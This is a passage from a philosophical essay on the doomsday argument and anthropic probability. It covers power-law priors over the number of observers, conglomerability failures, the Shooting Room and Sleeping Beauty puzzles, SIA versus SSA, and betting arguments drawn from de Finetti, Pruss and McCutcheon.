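The difference disappears because such a prior puts hardly any probability on large totals. If it starts at N = 1, it gives a 97% chance that no more than 20 people will ever live, in which case the bound is certain to hold. It also gives you a 73% chance of being the first person in history. Both ways of calculating the overall probability of the bound give 99.9%.

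Nobody holds that opinion about humanity, but you could reasonably use k = 2 with a large floor on N. The overall probability of the bound is then about 95%. Given a rank above the floor, the probability is still 99.75%, but ranks far below the floor bring the average down. Someone whose rank is less than a twentieth of the floor knows that the bound is false.

Some models of history lead to exponents above 1. Kopf and colleagues mention a population that grows exponentially at rate g until a disaster, which strikes at a constant rate d, destroys it. The chance that the population lasts at least a time t is e^(−dt), and the number of people born grows like e^(gt), so the chance that N exceeds x falls off as x^(−d/g). The prior therefore has an exponent of 1 + d/g, which is above 1 whenever disasters are possible. Gott's prior, 1/N, is the limit in which disasters become vanishingly rare compared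 with the rate of growth, which is a strange limit to take if we want the prior to describe how civilisations end.

Kopf and colleagues also ask for which exponents k your birth rank reduces the expected value of N from something enormous to a small multiple of n. This happens only when k is between 1 and 2. At k = 1.5, for instance, the doomsday argument reduces the expected total from infinity to 3n. When k is above 2, the expected total is already a small multiple of n once you know that N is at least n, so the argument adds little. When k is below 1, the expected total stays huge even after you take your rank into account. At k = 1, the posterior is proper but its expected value is infinite, so Gott can give a 95% limit on the number of people but no finite average.

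### Why 1/N passes

Let u be n/N, the fraction of all people born up to and including you. If we treat births as a continuous quantity, SSA makes u uniform between 0 and 1 given any N. Given n, a power-law prior makes the probability that u is at most t equal to t^k, which matches the uniform distribution only when k is 1, as in Gott's prior. Gott's prior therefore agrees with SSA on every question that depends only on u, including the twentyfold bound.

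This happens because 1/N is scale-invariant, with the same weight on every tenfold range of totals. SSA is also scale-invariant, since it constrains only the ratio of n to N. Learning that your rank is 60 billion rather than 60 therefore multiplies your whole forecast by a billion without changing its shape. A prior with any other exponent puts more weight on larger or smaller scales.

*The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* uses the same property to defend Gott against Olum. It argues that the chance of being born at all can be proportional to N only if there is a fixed number of possible people to compare N with, and a prior without a scale has no such number. On this view, 1/N is more a template for a probability distribution than a distribution itself.

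Agreement about u doesn't yet show that 1/N is safe for other questions about N and n. A theorem by Heath and Sudderth covers those questions. They call inferences coherent if no finite system of bets can exploit them, and prove that inferences are coherent exactly when they are the posterior of a finitely additive prior with total probability 1. They then consider problems in which the observation is the parameter plus noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the parameter. If the parameter can be any real number, a flat prior gives coherent posteriors. Their example uses normal noise, but they say any other distribution would work.

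To apply this to births, take logarithms:

ln n = ln N + ln u

Here ln N is the parameter, ln n is the observation and ln u is the noise. A flat prior on ln N is a 1/N prior on N, because equal steps in ln N are equal ratios of N. So Gott's posterior is coherent. Lane and Sudderth (1983), in *Coherent and continuous inference*, show that coherence is equivalent to the absence of strong inconsistency. So no bounded quantity depending on N and n can produce the conflict we found for k = 0.5.

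But the theorem applies only when N is continuous, and people come in whole numbers. To handle whole numbers, we can use a theorem from Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*. They compare the posterior from an improper prior with the posterior from a proper one. For each observation, they find the largest difference between the probabilities that the two posteriors give to the same event, then average these differences over the observations that the proper prior predicts. They prove that if the improper prior is strongly inconsistent, this average is at least some fixed positive amount, whatever proper prior you choose.

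Any proper prior gives the twentyfold bound a probability above 95%, averaged over ranks. The posterior from k = 0.5 never gives it more than 83%, so the two differ by at least 12 percentage points on average.

For whole numbers and k = 1, the posteriors from Gott's prior and from the same prior cut off at M differ most on the claim that N is above M. The cutoff makes this impossible, while Gott's posterior gives it a probability of about n/M. Averaged over the ranks that the cutoff prior predicts, the difference is about 1/(2 ln M), which is 1.8% when M is a trillion and slowly goes to zero as M grows. If 1/N were strongly inconsistent for whole numbers, the difference would not go to zero, so it isn't strongly inconsistent here either. But Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié warn that a weaker kind of inconsistency can remain even under a stricter form of convergence than this one.

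### A second civilisation

Gott's prior passes this test, but on de Finetti's reading the 1984 theorem implies that it still breaks the rule for some claim, and that claim need not be artificial.

Suppose there is a second civilisation, independent of ours, and you give its total number of observers the same 1/N prior as ours. This is Lévy's example of the two integers, with a 1/N prior instead of a flat one. Learning either total would still make you certain that the other is larger, because any improper power law puts finite weight below every number and infinite weight above it.

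Knowing your own birth rank is enough to break the rule, even if you never learn N₁. Suppose your reference class is our civilisation and you know your rank n in it. N₁ now has a proper posterior, n/N₁². For each value N₁ might take, N₂ is certain to be larger, so N₂ is certain to be larger overall, whatever your rank is. Yet before you knew your rank, you had no reason to treat the two civilisations differently, so the probability that N₂ is larger could be at most 1/2. Gott's prior therefore does break the rule in the partition by birth rank once we ask about something besides our own total.

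The result is hard to take seriously as an opinion about aliens. Knowing that about 60 billion people have been born here, and nothing about the aliens, you conclude that they will certainly outnumber us. An alien who knows only her own birth rank is just as certain that we will outnumber them. If you both knew both ranks, the two totals would have proper posteriors and the certainty would disappear. If the ranks are equal, each civilisation has an even chance of being the larger, and if hers is ten times yours, hers has a 95% chance. A cutoff on both totals also removes the certainty, but if you know only your own rank, a cutoff of 10^100 still leaves you 89% confident that they will outnumber us.

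I think the lesson is more about independence than about aliens. If you have no idea how large civilisations become, learning the size of one should tell you something about the others. You could model this by having both civilisations share a single unknown scale with a 1/N prior, with each total varying around that scale according to the same proper distribution. Learning N₁ then tells you roughly what the scale is, and N₂ has an even chance of being larger than N₁, whatever N₁ is. This removes the conflict for this pair, but it would return if you compared two groups of civilisations with independent scales, because the prior over the scale is still improper.

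### Ranks with probability zero

Someone might object that we made up the conditional probabilities that conflict. On de Finetti's reading, every rank has probability zero, as every ticket in his lottery does, so we can't calculate the probabilities given a rank by division.

Some definitions of conglomerability exclude such cases. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states the rule only for partitions whose members all have positive probability. According to *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral-statistical reliability balance in scientific inference* (2023), Peter Walley's version for imprecise probabilities is automatically satisfied when every member of the partition has probability zero. Under these definitions, the flat prior does not break the rule in the partition by birth rank.

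That seems to me too lenient, because the conditional probabilities aren't arbitrary. Someone with a flat prior regards any two totals as equally likely, and this strongly affects what they should conclude from a birth rank. Armstrong and Sudderth (1985), in *Locally Coherent Rates of Exchange*, make such opinions precise in terms of trades like the ones Bartha describes. With Gott's prior, for example, you would want a hundred tickets that pay a dollar if N is 1,000 in exchange for one that pays a dollar if N is 10. Armstrong and Sudderth call a set of exchange rates locally coherent if no finite combination of trades is sure to lose money whenever one of the events in it occurs. They prove that such rates correspond exactly to finitely additive conditional probabilities, including ones that condition on events of probability zero, and that you can always extend them to all events. So you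 can keep de Finetti's total probability of 1 and still have an opinion about how likely 10 is relative to 1,000.

For the flat prior, these comparisons determine the probability of the twentyfold bound without any cutoff. Suppose you know your rank n, and that N is either a or b, both at least n. The two totals were equally likely, and the likelihoods are 1/a and 1/b, so the odds of a against b are now b to a. Each total N therefore has a weight proportional to 1/N. These weights have about the same sum between n and 20n as between 20n and 400n, between 400n and 8,000n, and so on. If c is the probability of the bound given n, each of these ranges must have a probability of about c. There are infinitely many ranges, so if c were above zero, enough of them together would have a probability above 1. So c is zero, and anyone who regards all totals as equally likely has to be certain, given any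 rank, that the bound is false.

For exponents above 0, the comparisons fix the relative probabilities of the totals given your rank, and these have a finite sum. De Finetti's theory still lets you leave a share s of your probability outside every finite range of totals. The probability of the bound is then (1 − s) times the figure in the table. With k = 0.5, that figure is already too low, so any positive s widens the gap. With k = 1, the bound has probability 95% only if s is zero.

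Setting s to zero is natural because it follows from taking the limit of priors with cutoffs, or from Rényi's theory, in which the set of all histories that give you rank n has a finite weight that you can divide by. But it is an assumption about what to believe once you know your rank, and the 1/N weights alone don't imply it. The success of Gott's prior depends on this assumption, but exponents below 1 fail with or without it.

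## Infinite expected numbers of observers

A power-law prior with an exponent above 1 sums to one. It never violates conglomerability under SSA, but it still can under SIA, which multiplies the prior probability of each possible number of observers, N, by N. These products sum to the expected number of observers, which can be infinite even when the prior sums to one. Philosophers first encountered this problem in a thought experiment about dice.

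### The shooting room

John Leslie invented the Shooting Room story to support the doomsday argument. An executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two fair dice. If he rolls a double six, he shoots everyone in the room and stops. Otherwise he lets them go, calls in a new group and rolls again. The new groups have nine people, then ninety, then nine hundred, and so on. He is immortal and has an infinite population to draw on. A double six eventually comes up with probability 1, and when it does, 90% of everyone who ever entered will be in the room (or 100%, if it comes up on the first roll). Yet each person who enters has only a 1/36 chance of dying.

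Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, turn this into a disagreement between George, who has just entered the room, and his mother Tracy. George knows that he will die only if two fair dice show a double six, so he puts his chance of death at 1/36. Tracy hears later that the game is over and that George took part. She knows that 90% of the players died, and she knows nothing that sets George apart from the others, so she puts the chance that he died at 90%. Tracy's only extra information is that the game has ended, which both of them were certain all along would happen.

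The length of the game has a proper distribution. It lasts n rounds with probability (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/36, and these probabilities add up to 1. But George's probability of dying is at least 90% given any length of the game, and 1/36 given any round in which he might enter. This is the same pattern as in Flatland.

To find out where it comes from, Bartha and Hitchcock give everyone in the population a draft number. The executioner calls number 1 first, then numbers 2 to 10, then 11 to 100, and so on. Suppose that George's probabilities for his own draft number are countably additive and independent of the dice, and let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be his probabilities for being in the first group, the second, the third and so on. He enters with group m only if the first m − 1 rolls all miss, and he then dies with probability 1/36. So

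P(enters) = q₁ + q₂(35/36) + q₃(35/36)² + …

P(dies) = 1/36 × the same sum

and his probability of dying, given that he enters, is 1/36 whatever the q's are. Learning that the game has ended changes nothing, because that had probability 1 already.

Tracy arrived at 90% by assuming that George was equally likely to have any draft number, as in de Finetti's lottery. Countably additive probabilities have to favor low numbers. For example, if George has number i with probability 1/2ⁱ, he almost certainly has one of the first ten. If Tracy then hears that the game lasted three rounds, she should be 99.9% sure that he survived.

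Bartha and Hitchcock are uneasy about this, since neither George nor Tracy knows anything about how the executioner handed out the numbers. They therefore look at a truncated game, which stops after M rounds even if nobody has rolled a double six, with the last group going free. A finite population is now large enough, so George can be equally likely to have any number. If M is 500, the chance of getting through the whole game without a double six is less than one in a million. But such a game has an enormous number of players, so once George finds himself in the room, the probability that he is in one rises to about 157/162, or 97%. That leaves 5/162 for a game that ends with a double six, and

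P(dies | enters) = 5/162 × 9/10 = 1/36

Both George and Tracy are right. Before the game is over, George should think it has only a 3% chance of ending with a double six, so learning that it did is highly informative and raises the probability of his death from 1/36 to 90%.

For the original game, Bartha and Hitchcock let M be infinite. They use nonstandard analysis, which includes infinite and infinitesimal numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, to give every draft number the same infinitesimal probability. They then translate the results back into a game with ordinary rounds and players, where the probabilities are real-valued and finitely additive. Given that George enters, the probability that he dies is 1/36, the probability that the game ends at all is 5/162, and the probability that he dies if it ends is 90%.

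George starts out certain that the game will end, and on entering the room he becomes 97% confident that it will go on forever. This also breaks conglomerability. Whatever George's draft number is, the executioner will keep rolling after his turn until a double six comes up, so the game is certain to end given each number he might have. Yet without knowing his number, he gives the game only a 3% chance of ending.

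Leslie thought the answer depended on determinism. He said that if the laws of nature already fix how the dice will fall, George must expect disaster, because over 90% of the people in his position meet with disaster. Bartha and Hitchcock reply that George can't infer from determinism alone whether the game will end.

They do allow that a different game could change the answer. Suppose that the executioner has rolled the dice in advance and rigged the draft so that George is sure to take part. If George is equally likely to be any of the players, his chance of dying is

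1/36 × 100% + 35/36 × 90% = 90.3%

and it stays at 90.3% if he learns which round he is in. This is how SSA treats birth, and it is Olum's guaranteed experiment with dice. There is no conflict between the two partitions, but someone who applies SSA to the original game has to give 90% to a double six on fair dice that nobody has rolled yet.

### When the expected number of players is finite

The mathematician Randall McCutcheon thinks that none of these solutions works. *Unbounded expectations and the Shooting Room* (McCutcheon 2018), which he never published in a journal, starts with the philosopher William Eckhardt, who seems content with a probability of 1/36 before the roll and 90% after the game. A player who gives 1/36 now and is sure that she will later give at least 90% violates Reflection, the principle that your present probability should equal the average of the probabilities you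 expect to have later.

A countably additive prior over draft numbers avoids that problem but creates another. The players all have the same evidence, so presumably they should all have the same prior. Suppose each player assigns a 50% chance to having draft number 1. A bookmaker can sell each of three players a 50-cent ticket that pays a dollar if that player has number 1. At most one ticket can pay out, so together the three are sure to lose at least 50 cents. McCutcheon shows that a set of bets like this exists for any shared countably additive prior. A defender could answer that no single player has made a mistake, but it is odd for everyone to expect a low number when nearly everyone must be wrong.

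McCutcheon challenges the infinitesimal solution by asking for the chance that George survives and the next group dies. Based on the dice, this chance is 35/36 × 1/36, or 2.7%. But in a game that ends after at least three rounds, 9% of the players were in the second-to-last group, so Bartha and Hitchcock seem committed to a chance of 5/162 × 9/100 = 1/360, or 0.28%.

In the truncated game, the lower figure is correct because George, given that he enters, has about a 90% chance of being in the last permitted round, after which the executioner doesn't roll again. The original game has no last permitted round, so another roll follows every miss. McCutcheon's objection therefore looks right. Bartha and Hitchcock would have to explain why George should trust the known chances for his own roll but not for the next one.

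More constructively, McCutcheon argues that the paradox depends on the expected number of players being infinite. He compares the shooting room with what he calls the Brutal Room, where players lose their bets on any roll except a double six. The groups grow as before, but the game has only a 1/36 chance of continuing after each round, so the expected number of players is 35/26, or about 1.35.

A player can now have countably additive probabilities that fit everything she knows. She gives herself a 26/35 chance of being in the first round, and before the roll she has a 1/36 chance of winning. Afterwards all the players meet. With probability 13/18 she is the only one there and knows that she lost. Otherwise one in ten of the people present won, and she has no reason to think she is more or less likely than the others to have won, so her chance is 1/10. Her average chance of winning after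 the meeting is 5/18 × 1/10 = 1/36, the same as before the roll.

If the game continues past each round with probability p, the expected number of players is

1 + 9p(1 + 10p + (10p)² + …)

which is infinite when p is at least 1/10. Below that, McCutcheon finds no paradox. At exactly 1/10 the expectation is infinite, but a player's chance of losing is 90% given any round, and also 90% given any length of at least two rounds. The two figures conflict only when p is above 1/10. In Leslie's version, p is 35/36.

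### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Jacob Ross found a related conflict in 2010, in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the awakenings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one half, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say one third, because she should find the three possible awakenings equally likely.

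Ross argued that the usual reasons for answering one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem lead to a more general rule, the Generalised Thirder Principle. Under this rule, which Weatherson quotes in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (2013), Beauty's probability for each outcome should be proportional to the outcome's chance times the number of awakenings it brings. This is SIA with awakenings in place of observers.

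Now let the number of awakenings be 2ʲ with chance 1/2ʲ, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. There is a 50% chance of two awakenings, a 25% chance of four, and a 12.5% chance of eight. The chances add up to 1, but each of them multiplied by its number of awakenings gives

1/2ʲ × 2ʲ = 1

so the principle tells Beauty to find every j equally likely, which no countably additive probability allows. On Sunday she was nearly certain that j would be below 100. On waking, as she knew she would, she has to give that a probability of zero. Ross accepted both the principle and countable additivity, and concluded that Beauty faces a dilemma in which she can't be fully rational.

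Weatherson agrees that this is a serious problem for the general principle, but he thinks one can argue for one third without it. Suppose the experimenters toss the coin on Monday night. Given that today is Monday, the toss is still to come, so heads should have probability 1/2. On Wednesday, when the experiment is over, Beauty's probability for heads is presumably back at 1/2. She then knows that her last awakening was on Monday if the coin landed heads and on Tuesday if it landed tails. According to Weatherson, this is all she has learned since that awakening. So heads should also have probability 1/2 during an awakening, given that it is her last. Monday with heads is therefore as likely as Monday with tails and as likely as Tuesday with tails, so each has probability 1/3.

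These arguments cover only the first and last awakenings. If tails brings three awakenings instead of two, the Generalised Thirder Principle gives each of the four possibilities a probability of 1/4. Weatherson's two principles also permit 1/5 for Monday with heads, and 1/5, 2/5 and 1/5 for the three days with tails. Ross argued in *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity* that an earlier argument of Weatherson's led back to the general principle, and Weatherson concedes that the earlier argument was bad.

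That freedom has a drawback in Ross's example. If Beauty gives any nonzero chance to this awakening being her last, Weatherson's second principle makes the probability of the last awakening in a series of 2ʲ proportional to 1/2ʲ. Countable additivity requires the total probability of the series to shrink towards zero as j grows. Since the series contains 2ʲ awakenings, the average one must become vanishingly unlikely compared with the last. Beauty can therefore keep her probabilities countably additive only if she thinks, for no reason she could point to, that in a long series she is far more likely to be at the last awakening than at a typical earlier one.

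McCutcheon defends both the one-third answer and countable additivity, and blames the infinite expected number of awakenings. In *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings*, he argues that such cases are a problem for everyone, including halfers. Suppose a judge has sentenced Beauty to a series of dreary awakenings. Two teams of scientists, Dull and Duller, have each drawn a number of awakenings from Ross's distribution, and she has picked Dull. The judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to Duller, and she accepts, since she has no reason to prefer either team. He then tells her Dull's number and offers to let her switch back for twice that many awakenings. That number is finite, while her expected sentence with Duller is infinite even after halving, so she switches back and serves twice her original sentence.

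The story closely resembles Lévy's example of the two integers. Learning either number makes the other team look worse, though Beauty was indifferent before. But here the probabilities are countably additive, and the problem comes only from infinite expected values. McCutcheon concludes that a rational agent who cares about each awakening without limit already needs a finite expected number of them, so the conflict between Ross's two principles adds no new dilemma.

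He also has a betting argument against giving up countable additivity. Someone draws ten numbers from de Finetti's lottery and reveals them one at a time. Before each is revealed, you may pay a dollar for a ticket that pays two dollars if the number is larger than all those before it. You are certain you will win each time, so you buy all ten tickets. Now suppose a separate agent does this for every possible order of the same ten numbers. The second number is the larger of the first two for at most half the agents, the third is the largest of the first three for at most a third, and so on. The agents therefore win at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93 tickets each on average. Each pays ten dollars and gets back less than six on average, whatever the ten numbers are.

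McCutcheon also observes that nobody could carry out Ross's experiment in a world with a reasonably steady risk of death. That reply holds for one person's awakenings but not for the number of people in history, because a population can grow while each person's risk stays the same.

### SIA and the exponent of the prior

In *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999), Bartha and Hitchcock find the same cancellation as Olum in simple cases, but suggest that more complex ones call for nonstandard probabilities. An infinite expected number of observers is one reason why the simple calculation might need such help. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, writes SIA with its normalising constant, which for a distribution over N comes to

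P(N | you exist) = N × P(N) / E(N)

where E(N) is the expected number of observers under the prior. If E(N) is infinite, dividing by it gives every total a probability of zero.

SIA lowers the exponent of a power-law prior by one, so the SSA results in the last section carry over with k − 1 in place of k. Given a large n, the probability that N exceeds 20n is about 20^−(k−1) under SIA. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but it follows from the formula already derived for a known birth rank.

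| Exponent k of the prior | Expected N under the prior | Weight of N under SIA | Probability of the twentyfold bound given a large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | infinite | 1/N^0.2 | 45% |
| 1.5 | infinite | 1/N^0.5 | 78% |
| 2 | infinite | 1/N | 95% |
| 3 | finite | 1/N² | 99.75% |

Given any N, the bound still holds with a probability above 95%. For k = 1.5, partitioning by N and partitioning by birth rank therefore give conflicting results, as they did for k = 0.5 under SSA, even though the prior over N is now proper. The same conflict arises for every k between 1 and 2, provided the bound is wide enough when k is close to 2. At k = 2, SIA gives the same weights as Gott's prior, and the two partitions agree on the twentyfold bound. For any k above 2, the expected number of observers is finite, so SIA gives an ordinary probability distribution and the rule holds in every countable partition.

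McCutcheon's games fit on the same scale. If each round multiplies the total number of players by ten and the game continues with probability 1/10, the chance of more than x players falls roughly as 1/x, so k = 2. Ross's example also has k = 2, because each doubling of the awakenings halves the chance. In the shooting room, k is about 1.01, so the weights under SIA are nearly flat.

Exponents between 1 and 2 can easily arise in a model of human history. In the model that Kopf and colleagues mention, the population grows at rate g and faces disasters at rate d, so k is 1 + d/g. The expected number of observers is therefore infinite whenever d is no larger than g. If growth is 1% a year and the risk of disaster is 0.2% a year, k is 1.2. The number of people ever born then takes about 300 years to grow twentyfold, and the chance of avoiding disaster for that long is e^−0.6, or 55%. The twentyfold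 bound therefore holds with probability 45%, the same figure that SIA gives.

SSA gives 97% for the same bound. Its extra factor of 1/N turns the survival probability from e^(−dt) into e^(−(d+g)t), so you have to forecast as if the yearly risk were 1.2%, although it is 0.2% in the model. This effective risk rises with the population's growth rate. The shooting room has the same problem, since SSA gives 90% there to an event with a known chance of 1/36.

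This is a real drawback of SSA, and it weakens the conglomerability argument against SIA. Someone who uses SIA and knows her birth rank has a proper probability distribution over N that agrees with the known chances. She runs into trouble only when she ignores her rank and looks for a single overall probability. SSA gives her one, but only if she distrusts the chances. If the risk of disaster is itself a guess, as it surely is for humanity, distrusting it is less absurd than distrusting the known odds of a pair of fair dice.

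Exponential growth can't go on forever. Suppose it must stop at some largest total M, and that histories which would have gone further end with exactly M observers. The expected number is then finite and the rule holds. But if k = 1.5 and totals start at 1, the prior probability that history reaches M is about 1/√M, which is one in a trillion if M is 10²⁴. Histories that reach M have a combined weight under SIA of M × 1/√M, or √M, and all shorter histories together have almost the same weight. Someone who uses SIA therefore gives about a 50% chance to history reaching its upper limit, however large that limit is, before she takes her birth rank into account. If she then learns that her rank is 60 billion, the chance drops to about one in four million. As with the flat prior, the probabilities she assigns before learning her rank depend on people with ranks near the cutoff.

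### Infinitely many actual observers

So far, each possible history has contained finitely many observers, even when their expected number was infinite. But as Gunter points out, if you assign any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers, you must be certain under SIA that you live in one. Many cosmologists take such universes seriously on other grounds. Once you are certain that N is infinite, the prior over N no longer matters, but you still need probabilities for which observer you are.

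Pruss (2013), in *The Measure Problem*, argues that if there are infinitely many observers, no probabilities for which one you are would be acceptable. Suppose that infinitely many people share all your evidence. If you thought you were more likely to be observer 5 than observer 8, everyone else with that evidence would think the same about themselves, and you would all disagree about who is observer 5 despite having the same evidence. So you must be equally likely to be any of the observers, just as each ticket is equally likely to win de Finetti's lottery. Such probabilities violate conglomerability in some countable partition, by the 1984 theorem of Schervish and colleagues. Pruss uses a game with two random numbers to argue that they are no guide to belief.

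If Pruss is right, this affects far more than cosmology. When you roll a die in such a universe, infinitely many people with the same memories roll a one, and infinitely many roll something else. He concludes that you couldn't say how likely a one is, and that any scientific argument for such a universe would undermine itself, because it relies on observations you could no longer use as evidence.

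Cosmologists usually try to recover probabilities by counting observers inside a finite region and letting the region grow. This works for the die, since the proportion of ones tends to 1/6. But the answer depends on how the region grows, and Pruss thinks it shouldn't. He imagines infinitely many red and blue balls, one of which has your name inside. You will win a million dollars if that ball is blue. If you line up the balls with red ones at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and blue ones everywhere else, the proportion of blue balls along the line tends to 100%. But rearranging the balls can't improve your chances. He argues that the arrangement of observers in space is irrelevant for the same reason.

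Ignoring the arrangement doesn't help either, as another of his puzzles shows. Infinitely many people each roll a die without seeing the result. On each of the next six days, the organisers put the players in pairs and give each pair a sealed chest. A player's name is in her pair's chest only on the day that matches her roll. The organisers know the rolls and choose the pairs so that every chest contains exactly one name, which they can do because infinitely many players rolled each number. If the chance that today's chest contains Smith's name is 1/6, and the chance for her partner is the same, the two chances add up to 1/3, although the chest certainly contains one of their names. If the chance is 1/2 every day, Smith's chances over the six days add up to 3, although her name appears exactly once.

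Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, start from the opposite worry, that cosmology ends in paralysing scepticism if observations can't count for or against theories with infinitely many observers. They describe two theories that differ in the value of a physical constant. If the first theory is true, about one in 20 of the people who perform an experiment get a particular result. If the second is true, one in 1,000 do. Anyone who gets that result should favor the first theory by about 50 to 1, even though both theories imply that somebody gets it. With infinitely many experimenters, the same reasoning needs some way of weighting them.

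Dorr and Arntzenius respond by letting a rational person's priors cover claims about who and where she is as well as claims about the universe. They don't require these priors to be countably additive or uniform. They point out that it is very hard to say what a uniform prior would be in an infinite case, and that where this can be said, someone with a uniform prior typically learns nothing about the world from any finite amount of evidence. They would judge a prior partly by whether it favors simple hypotheses. They say this framework can make sense of how cosmologists reason about infinite populations.

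Giving some observers more weight than others means rejecting Pruss's premise that all observers must be equally likely. The weights can then add up to 1, and the 1984 theorem no longer applies. Pruss notes that his premise fails for measures that count only a finite subset of the observers. But unequal weights again face his point about disagreement, and also McCutcheon's bookmaker, who profits whenever everyone expects to be one of the favored few. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) consider biased weights as a defense against the sceptical thought that you might be a Boltzmann brain, a short-lived observer produced by a random fluctuation. They conclude that such bias also leads to puzzles about deferring to known chances and about Reflection.

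One could also deny that rationality settles the matter. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that neither indifference among observers nor any other popular rule for assigning these probabilities is an a priori principle of rationality. If so, Pruss's premise has no special authority, but neither does SSA or SIA, and the paper warns that we may also have to give up some reasoning about multiverses and Boltzmann brains. Dorr and Arntzenius offer the better reply to Pruss for someone who wants to keep that reasoning, since a biased prior at least allows observations to count as evidence.

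## Whether rational belief must be conglomerable

Suppose Clara has a flat prior over N, accepts SSA and does not yet know her birth rank. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays $1 if N is at most 20 times her rank (the twentyfold bound). Whatever N is, the bound fails for fewer than one rank in twenty. The ticket is therefore worth more than 95 cents to her given any value of N, and she buys it for 94 cents.

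The bookmaker then tells her her rank. Because her prior is flat, she becomes certain that the bound is false, as she would have at any other rank. She is therefore glad to sell the ticket back for one cent, which leaves her with a loss of 93 cents. The bookmaker could count on this without knowing anything about her rank or the future of humanity.

With an exponent of 0.5, Clara's probability for the bound never exceeds 83.1% once she knows her rank, so she would sell the ticket for 84 cents and lose 10 cents. With Gott's prior, she would still value the ticket at about 95 cents at any large rank, so the bookmaker could not profit this way.

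Clara might try to protect herself by valuing the ticket at nothing from the start, since that is what she will think it is worth at every rank. The bookmaker can then exploit her with bets that depend on the total. He buys the ticket from her for one cent. For every possible total, he also sells her a 94-cent ticket on the same bound, with the sale cancelled and refunded unless N equals that total. Exactly one of these sales goes ahead. If the bound holds, Clara and the bookmaker owe each other a dollar, so she loses 93 cents whether or not it holds. Stewart and Nielsen describe the general argument, in which conditional bets like these guarantee a loss to anyone whose probabilities break the rule.

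She could also decline to put any price on the ticket. Bartha allows this, since he holds that you can have exchange rates between bets without having a price for each. But then she turns down a ticket at 94 cents that she would value at more than 95 cents if she knew N, whatever N was.

### Paying not to know

Pruss turns Lévy's example of the two integers into a game that shows the same problem. You and an opponent each draw a number from de Finetti's lottery, and the larger number wins. You see your own number first, and whatever it is, you are certain you have lost.

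Pruss then adds a side bet, which stays open until both players reveal their numbers. You receive $1 if your opponent's number is larger and pay $1,000 if yours is. Before you look, you think each of you is equally likely to win, so accepting the bet is worth

1/2 × $1 − 1/2 × $1,000 = −$499.50

After you look, you will be certain of winning the dollar, and you will accept. You should therefore be willing to pay up to $499.50 now to avoid seeing your own number. (Pruss rounds this to $500.)

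The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that ordinary probabilities never justify paying to avoid information. You can always ignore free information and do what you would have done without it, so it cannot make your prospects worse. Pruss credits Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld with showing that Good's result always fails for probabilities that break conglomerability. For example, once Clara has bought her ticket, she should be willing to pay 94 cents to stop the bookmaker from telling her when she was born.

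Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld call this kind of inference "reasoning to a foregone conclusion". Normally an experiment that could raise your confidence in a hypothesis could also lower it. Someone whose probabilities aren't conglomerable can find an experiment that will raise her confidence however it comes out. Clara, for example, will become certain that history has hardly begun once she looks up her birth rank, whatever it is. In a blog post, Pruss (2012) calls it pathological to keep a low probability for a claim when you know that every possible answer would raise it.

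### Reflection and its exceptions

Clara also violates Reflection, the principle that McCutcheon invoked in the shooting room. In Bas van Fraassen's 1984 formulation, your probability for a claim, given that your later probability for it will be p, should be p. Clara knows that she will later give the bound a probability of zero, so Reflection requires her to give it zero now. But her opinions about each possible N support at least 95%.

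Reflection is easier to accept than conglomerability because it applies only to questions whose answers you expect to learn, whereas conglomerability covers every partition. The 1984 theorem guarantees that conglomerability fails for some question, but it may be one that nobody is ever in a position to answer. People can learn their birth rank, however, so Reflection can apply to it.

Reflection also has exceptions. If you expect to be drunk tonight and convinced that you can drive home safely, you shouldn't be convinced of it now. A bookmaker could profit from your change of mind, but drink would have caused the change, and your present opinion might be sensible. Howson therefore limits Reflection to later opinions that you reach by a sound method. Clara expects to stay sober and forget nothing. She will learn one true fact and update her beliefs by applying Bayes's theorem, which is called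 conditionalising. Reflection therefore applies to her unless conditionalising is itself unsound.

### De Finetti's defense

De Finetti thought such results were only the usual surprises of moving from the finite to the infinite, and would stop looking paradoxical once people got used to them. He also had a reply to the bookmaker. His own lottery seems to guarantee a loss, because each ticket is worth nothing to you, so you should be willing to give them all away and promise a dollar to whoever holds the winning one. But this assumes that a collection of fair bets is itself fair. De Finetti pointed out that because people dislike risk, this is not strictly true even for two or three bets, though it is close enough when the stakes are small. He thought extending it to infinitely many bets begged the question, so he counted a set of probabilities as coherent if no finite set of bets could guarantee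 a loss.

Other arguments for the axioms of probability don't obviously force him to accept countable additivity. Howson notes that Leonard Savage's theory, which derives probabilities from preferences, yields countable additivity only with an extra continuity assumption. The same seems to be true of arguments that derive the axioms from the aim of having accurate beliefs.

De Finetti's reply works better for the lottery than for Clara, who makes just two trades and never risks more than 94 cents. The bookmaker's guarantee depends on the price she would accept at each of infinitely many ranks, but she will carry out only one of those sales. His defenders could still say that her plan amounts to infinitely many bets, but an aversion to accumulating risks is a poor reason to worry about sales that never take place.

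De Finetti was on stronger ground with Dubins's example of the number on a screen, where you give the coin and the lottery a probability of 1/2 each but will be certain of the coin whatever number appears. De Finetti proposed a different way to bet. Choose a threshold, say 10. If the number is at most 10, bet on the coin, and if it is larger, bet on the lottery. You lose only when the coin produces a number above 10, so your chance of winning is

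1 − 1/2 × 1/2¹⁰ = 99.95%

A higher threshold does even better. Someone who conditionalises will bet on the coin every time, even though the probabilities she had before looking imply that she will win only half the time.

### Howson's change of mind

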